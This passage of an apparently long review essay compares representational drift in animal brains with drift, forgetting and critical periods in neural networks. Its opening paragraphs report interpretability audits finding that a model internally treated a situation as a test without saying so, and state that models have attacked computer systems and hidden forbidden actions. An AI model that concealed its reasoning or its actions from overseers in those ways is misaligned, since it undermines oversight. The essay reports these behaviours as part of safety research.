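Both findings compare different models rather than checkpoints of one training run. The newer models may differ from the older ones in size, data and design as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparisons cannot show that repetition caused the change. A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still usually write them, but a harmless-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence than before because the model depends on it less.

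A chain of thought can also omit something that affects behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a language model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes a record of the activity in writing, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

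Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to audit the model. They found cases where its internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention one, and they checked the findings with independent methods. Such checks are necessary because the training that produces the descriptions rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth or readability. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they evaluated. A model's written reasoning can therefore become less useful while researchers' access to its internal activity improves.

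### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Two leading groups have stopped making a full explanation of networks their main goal. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to specific safety problems, and would measure progress by experiment. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail.

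Lindsey says Anthropic needs interpretability now to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to predict how training will shape later models. Monitoring internal activity directly is more urgent because written reasoning may become less informative. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each decision. They can often find this out without a complete account of the network.

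Researchers have found it difficult to explain networks completely, but translating their internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The difficulty of explaining large, complex finished models is not evidence that a network becomes harder to explain as its training continues. In the 1-billion-weight models that Bayazit and colleagues examined, the features became easier to name during training.

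## Whether the brain's plasticity is a good comparison

The features that Pythia-1B used to choose verb forms kept changing long after its accuracy had levelled off. In animals, too, different neurons come to encode a familiar place or smell over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Brains also keep learning for a lifetime and replay their own past activity during sleep. They may therefore be a good guide to what repetition does to networks, but only if the two resemble each other for similar reasons.

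### Drift in three parts of the brain

The hippocampus, which is essential for memories of events, contains place cells, each most active when the animal is in a particular spot. *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1* (Lee and Brandon, 2023) calls a 2013 experiment a landmark. Researchers fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of four mice and, over 45 days, followed 515 to 1,040 cells per mouse in CA1, one part of the hippocampus, as the mice ran along a familiar 84 cm track.

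The set of cells that encoded the track kept changing. Two sessions five days apart had about 25% of their place cells in common, and two sessions 30 days apart had about 15%. But a cell that had a preferred spot on both days usually had the same one. A program fitted to one day's recordings, using only these shared cells, could still locate the mouse 30 days later with a typical error of 7 to 13 cm.

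Other groups have seen preferred spots move. According to *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* (2022), some experiments found that maps of one place on different days can differ as much as maps of two different places.

Drift was more complete in the olfactory cortex, which processes smells. *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) recorded 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days and presented the same odours every eight days. A neuron's responses on one day predicted 52% of the variation in its responses eight days later, but only 8% after 32 days. Fewer than 3% of the neurons responded stably throughout. A classifier trained to recognise odours from the first day's activity did little better than chance on the last day's.

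Neither the proportion of neurons that responded to an odour nor the mice's behaviour changed much. After Schoonover and colleagues paired one odour with a mild foot shock, the mice kept retreating from it, although its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that responses in the olfactory bulb, one step earlier in the pathway, stay fairly stable for months, so the drift probably does not come from the incoming signal.

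In the visual cortex, drift depends on what the animal sees. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, imaged thousands of neurons in 12 mice once a week for five to seven weeks. The mice watched stripes moving at 12 different angles and a 30-second film of natural scenes. Of the neurons tuned to the angle of the stripes, 96% kept their preferred angle to within one step. Responses to the film changed progressively, even in neurons that responded stably to the stripes. In a few of the mice, the difference in drift between the film and the stripes was small or absent.

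Some of the measured drift may come from changes in the animal's behavior. A mouse that looks at a picture differently gives its neurons different input, and *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) found that such changes contribute to the drift. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since *Hippocampal Representational Drift Persists in a Stable Multisensory Virtual Environment* (2025) found drift under much tighter control of the surroundings.

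Drift is not universal either. The review *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) cites bats whose place cells stay exceptionally stable on fixed flight routes, and neurons in monkeys that prefer the same faces for months.

### What repeated exposure does

Repetition speeds up drift in the hippocampus. In *Active experience, not time, determines within-day representational drift in dorsal CA1*, Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues (2023) let mice run on two similar, familiar tracks for different lengths of time on the same day. The longer a group of mice spent running on a track, the more their hippocampal map of it had changed by the next visit, regardless of how much time had passed between visits. They conclude that the drift comes from updating a memory, not from passively forgetting it.

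Lee and Brandon describe a study in which Geva and colleagues followed mice in two familiar environments for several weeks. Experience changed where the cells were active, and the passage of time changed how active they were.

The olfactory cortex shows the opposite effect of repetition. When Schoonover and colleagues presented odours every day, the pattern of activity for each one drifted by about 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 degrees for unfamiliar odours. (Two patterns 90 degrees apart are unrelated.) Once the daily exposure stopped, the patterns for the familiar odours drifted as fast as the others. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* reports that in the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control behaviour, drift was equally small after a week of daily practice and a week without any.

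Repetition therefore does not always make neural codes change faster, even within one species. An argument based on the olfactory cortex could reach the opposite conclusion from one based on the hippocampus.

### How a network drifts among equally good solutions

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, explain how a network can drift after it has learned its task. The idea is easiest to see with two weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by u to get the activity of a hidden unit, then multiplies that by w to get its output:

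h = u·x

output = w·u·x

If the correct output always equals the input x, every pair of weights with w·u = 1 produces it exactly. For an input of 1, u = 2 and w = 0.5 give a hidden activity of 2, while u = 0.1 and w = 10 give 0.1. The output is 1 in both cases. Someone who recorded only the hidden unit would see a twentyfold difference in its response to the same input.

The loss pushes the weights back when their product moves away from 1, but it is the same for every pair whose product is 1. If noise in the training examples makes the correct output look like 1.5 on one step and 0.5 on the next, gradient descent with a step size η of 0.1 moves the weights (u, w) from (2, 0.5) to (2.025, 0.6) and then to about (1.982, 0.455). Their product stays fairly close to 1, but the weights do not return to where they started.

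In this small example, noise gradually moves the two weights toward equal size. For an input of 1, each step multiplies u² − w² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error on that step. Once the weights are equal in size, only their product fluctuates.

Larger networks have more freedom. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analysed a two-layer linear network with weight decay, which settles the overall size of the weights. The hidden activity patterns for all inputs can still rotate together, like points on a turning globe, as long as the output weights rotate with them. They divided the effect of each training step into two parts:

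- Movement away from the set of perfect solutions raises the average loss. Later steps reverse it, so it stays small.
- Movement along the set leaves the average loss unchanged. Nothing reverses it, so it adds up to a random walk.

The second part is zero when the weights are exactly on the set and grows as the first part moves them off it. Drift is therefore much slower than the ordinary fluctuations and very sensitive to the learning rate. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) shows that in such cases drift per step is proportional to the cube of the learning rate (η³), so doubling the learning rate makes drift about eight times as fast.

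The same work shows that input the network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. In one of its networks, if relevant input has a variance of 1 in every direction, the rate is proportional to

k · v² / (1 − v)

where k is the number of irrelevant directions in the input and v is the variance along each. Raising v from 0.1 to 0.2 makes drift 4.5 times as fast, although the task and the network's performance on it stay the same.

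Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's theory predicts that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly, as in the olfactory cortex, but it does not predict the faster drift that experience causes in the hippocampus. Both analyses also assume that the data come from an unchanging source, whereas an animal keeps encountering new things.

### Drift under four training methods

In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (August 2026), Si and Qin examined drift in networks that learn one task after another. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on a sequence of tasks and, after each one, recorded its internal activity for the same images from the first task. They compared ordinary ("naive") training with three methods that reduce forgetting.

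One of these, elastic weight consolidation, protects individual weights by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier tasks, Fᵢ estimates how much those tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets how strongly the weights are protected. Distillation instead penalises changes in the network's outputs, and replay mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data.

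| Method | Learning and memory | Internal activity for the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | Learned each new task but quickly lost earlier ones | Changed as the network forgot, so this is not drift |
| Weight protection | Learned later tasks poorly | Almost frozen |
| Distillation | Remembered more than naive training and kept learning | Drifted at an intermediate rate |
| Replay | Remembered the most overall and kept learning | Drifted steadily with each new task |

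With replay, later layers drifted faster than earlier ones, but images of the same category stayed grouped together. Si and Qin found a similar pattern in a recurrent network, which carries activity forward from one moment to the next. They trained it on 18 tasks like those psychologists give to animals and people. With replay, its accuracy on almost every earlier task stayed at 95% or higher. Yet after 17 further tasks, the correlation between its old and new activity over a whole trial had fallen to 0.59. The timing of individual units' activity changed most, and their average activity least.

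These results make it plausible that brains drift because they protect what they can do without keeping each connection fixed. But several learning processes could produce the same pattern, and the match with animals is only partial. Si and Qin's networks preserved the relations between categories, whereas in the olfactory cortex the relations between dissimilar odours changed along with the responses of single neurons. The experiment also doesn't rank the four methods, because weight protection was so strong that it prevented much of the later learning. A weaker penalty would have allowed more change.

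### Early learning that is hard to undo

Some early experiences change the brain in ways that later experience does not reverse. If one of a kitten's eyes stays closed for a few weeks early in life, most cells in its visual cortex stop responding to that eye, and the eye still sees poorly after it opens. The same treatment has little effect on an adult cat. Biologists call the period when the brain is this sensitive a critical period.

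Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) looked for a similar effect in artificial networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They trained image classifiers on blurred photographs, imitating the effect of a cataract, and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never reached normal accuracy, however much they trained on sharp images afterwards. A temporary blur did the most damage early in training. Temporarily turning the photographs upside down caused no lasting harm, which suggests that the missing fine detail caused the damage, rather than the change of task.

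"Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks" measured how strongly a network's outputs depended on its weights. This dependence rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the strong connections formed in that early phase changed little afterwards.

The result resembles the harm from warm starts, in which a network that first trains on part of its data ends up less accurate. It also shows that a critical period does not require biological ageing. In animals, chemical and structural changes during development help to start and end this period, while in a network the cause must come from training. That may make the damage easier to repair. Lyle and colleagues removed the harm from warm starts by controlling the size of the weights and raising the learning rate again, though they did not test blurred images.

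*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compares people and networks directly. The researchers asked 207 people to sort pictures of eight bugs into "good" and "bad". A single feature, such as the shape of the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Each person had 240 trials with feedback, in one of three orders that all showed each bug equally often. For each person, the researchers also trained a small network on the same sequence.

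People and networks both learned the simple rule first. In the mixed order, people classified only 44% of the exceptions correctly in the first block of trials, which is worse than guessing, because they applied the rule to them. The order had a large effect on how many learners went on to master the exceptions:

| Order of examples | People who learned the rule and its exceptions | Networks that did |
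|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65% | 51% |
| Mixed throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19% | 29% |

Rubruck and colleagues explain the result by compression. A network that relies on one feature stops responding much to the others. With little activity from those features, their weights receive only weak gradients, so the network is slow to discover that they matter. The researchers measured compression with the participation ratio,

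(Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

where λₖ is the variance of the hidden activity along direction k. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3 if it is spread equally over three. When exceptions became more common, the networks' hidden activity ended up less compressed, and the least compressed networks classified the exceptions best.

If the explanation is right, learners who have compressed more should gain more from seeing the exceptions late. In a second experiment with 1,027 people, some first practised a rule that needed one feature and others a rule that needed two. Starting with simple examples raised the share who mastered the exceptions from 42% to 79% in the one-feature group and from 51% to 73% in the two-feature group. Networks showed the same difference in accuracy on exceptions, but it disappeared when the researchers froze the hidden layer so that its activity could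 not become more or less compressed.

The agreement is less independent than it appears in the table, because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match people's average accuracy. They also couldn't measure compression in people's brains, so they relied on reaction times instead. Order affected the networks partly because they did better on whatever they had seen last. After extra training on a balanced mixture, seeing exceptions first no longer did any harm, but a smaller benefit from seeing them last remained.

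Simple examples help here, while blurred photographs do lasting harm, because the bugs kept all their features throughout and the photographs lack detail that the network will need later. Exceptions also made up half of the final block, which gave learners a strong reason to use the features they had neglected. An early heuristic is therefore not harmful in itself, and how easily a learner gets past it depends on the examples that follow.

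### Replay in sleep and training on model output

Sleep seems to be the closest biological parallel to recursive training. While an animal sleeps or rests, its hippocampus reactivates sequences of activity from earlier experience, mostly during brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples. This replay reproduces some of the order and structure of the original experience. For example, if a rat has run past four places, the place cells that fired at each one may fire again in the same order.

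Replay differs from the original experience. A run that took several seconds may replay in a fraction of a second, and a replay may cover only part of the route or go through it backwards. In this respect, replay is more like a model's output than a stored recording.

Even so, replay appears to help preserve memories. Lee and Brandon cite a study in which replay predicted the long-term stability of the hippocampal map. They speculate that replay and waking experience could have opposite effects on drift, but no experiment had yet separated their effects.

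Replay during sleep differs from recursive training mainly because the animal wakes up and has new experiences that can correct its errors. Suppose each night's replay adds a random error of typical size 1 to some remembered quantity, and each day's experience removes a tenth of the accumulated error. After 365 nights without correction, the error would typically be about 19. With daily correction, it levels off at around 2. Recursive training under replacement resembles the nights alone. Adding new real data in each generation, as in the "fresh data" loop of Alemohammad and colleagues, is closer to the full cycle of nights and days.

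The brain may also keep internally generated activity partly separate from activity about its surroundings. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (2025) describes moments when the waking hippocampus briefly represents a place where the animal is not. Activity during sleep partly predicted these patterns. They occurred mainly at the peaks of theta, a regular brain rhythm, while activity about the animal's actual location occurred at the troughs. Web text has no such timing signal, so a developer has to infer which passages a model wrote. The recordings don't show whether the brain uses the separation to protect its memories from its own errors.

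Si and Qin's networks replay exact copies of old training examples, so errors cannot build up in the examples themselves. This process differs from replay in the hippocampus, and Si and Qin state that it is not a model of it. Its success is better evidence for keeping real data than for training on model output.

### Whether drift helps learning

One argument that drift is beneficial is that a network needs freedom to change its old representations to learn new ones. Si and Qin tested this by penalizing changes in the replay network's activity on the first task. A stronger penalty reduced drift without harming accuracy on that task, but the network learned later tasks less well. This does not establish that drift itself helps, because the penalty may also have blocked other changes that the new tasks required.

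*Drift to Remember* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim. Its system, DriftNet, uses noise to move a network among several good solutions for each task, then stores the solutions in groups. For each new input, it uses the group whose solutions give the most similar answers. After learning CIFAR-10's ten categories two at a time, DriftNet classified 80% of the images correctly. A network trained on all the categories together reached 84%, and a comparison system that kept only a fixed number of recent copies of the network reached 19%.

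DriftNet remembers old tasks largely because it stores old weights and can choose among them. Drift makes the choice easier by producing varied solutions that give similar outputs on familiar inputs and different outputs on others. Nothing suggests that a brain keeps complete copies of its earlier connections, so the experiment is weak evidence of what drift does in animals.

Another possibility is that drift records time. If the cells that represent a room change from week to week, the set of active cells could show when a visit took place as well as where. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* (2015) develops this idea from recordings of mice in two familiar environments. Drift would then be useful for remembering separate events, but not necessarily for learning new tasks.

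Van der Veldt and colleagues argue that drift is a by-product. In their view, connections in the brain turn over constantly, new learning disturbs old representations, and further learning repairs the damage without restoring the original pattern, so behaviour stays stable while activity changes. They expect artificial networks to drift in the same way if developers combine methods that preserve plasticity, such as resetting little-used units, with methods that prevent forgetting, such as replay. Drift would then be a sign that the system balances plasticity and retention well, and adding more of it would not improve learning.

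An experiment on mice gives evidence against the simplest version of this view, in which drift is only random noise within the cells that drift. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, an area that sends signals towards CA1, while mice revisited familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly. They also found that drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes instead of building up continuously. Drift that depends on a particular circuit could still be a side effect of what the circuit does.

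New learning also affects drift differently in animals and networks. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite a simulation by Pashakhanloo in which learning further tasks sped up drift in the representations of old ones. But in mice, Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv found that new experiences elsewhere slowed the drift of a familiar place's representation (*Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*). If drift were simply the damage that new memories do to old ones, new experiences should have sped it up.

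On present evidence, it is safer to view drift in artificial networks as a by-product, because known training processes produce it whether or not it is useful. Whether drift in the hippocampus is also a by-product is an open question. A good test would reduce drift without changing an animal's experience, as GoodSmith and colleagues did, and then measure how well the animal learns something new and tells similar events apart.

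### Where the comparison fails

Brains and networks change their connections in different ways. Gradient descent adjusts a weight according to its effect on the final loss, and that effect depends on every later layer. A synapse, as far as anyone knows, has access mainly to local signals, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins and chemicals released nearby. Under a simple Hebbian rule, for example, a connection grows stronger when its two neurons are active together.

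This difference weakens the comparison of drift less than it weakens other comparisons. Pashakhanloo found that irrelevant input causes drift under Hebbian rules as well as gradient descent, though the exact rates differed. *Hebbian learning accounts for the effects of experience and novel exposure* (2025) reports that a local rule can also account for the effects of experience in mice. But the explanations of lost plasticity in networks rely on details of gradient descent, such as units that receive no gradient and step sizes that are small relative to the weights. These details may have no counterpart in the brain.

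Animals also differ from language models in that they receive new input from the world throughout their lives, and partly choose it by moving around. A language model receives only what its developers put in the training set, and under replacement that set contains only another model's output. The brain's ability to learn for decades while replaying its own activity therefore doesn't show that replacement is safe, because no healthy animal experiences that condition.

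A brain also cannot start again from scratch, whereas developers can discard a network's weights and train a new network from the data alone, as happens in every generation of many experiments on model collapse. A single brain has to build on the connections it already has, so it is comparable at most to a network that developers keep retraining. When each network is trained from scratch only on the previous one's output, the closer human comparison is iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns from the person before.
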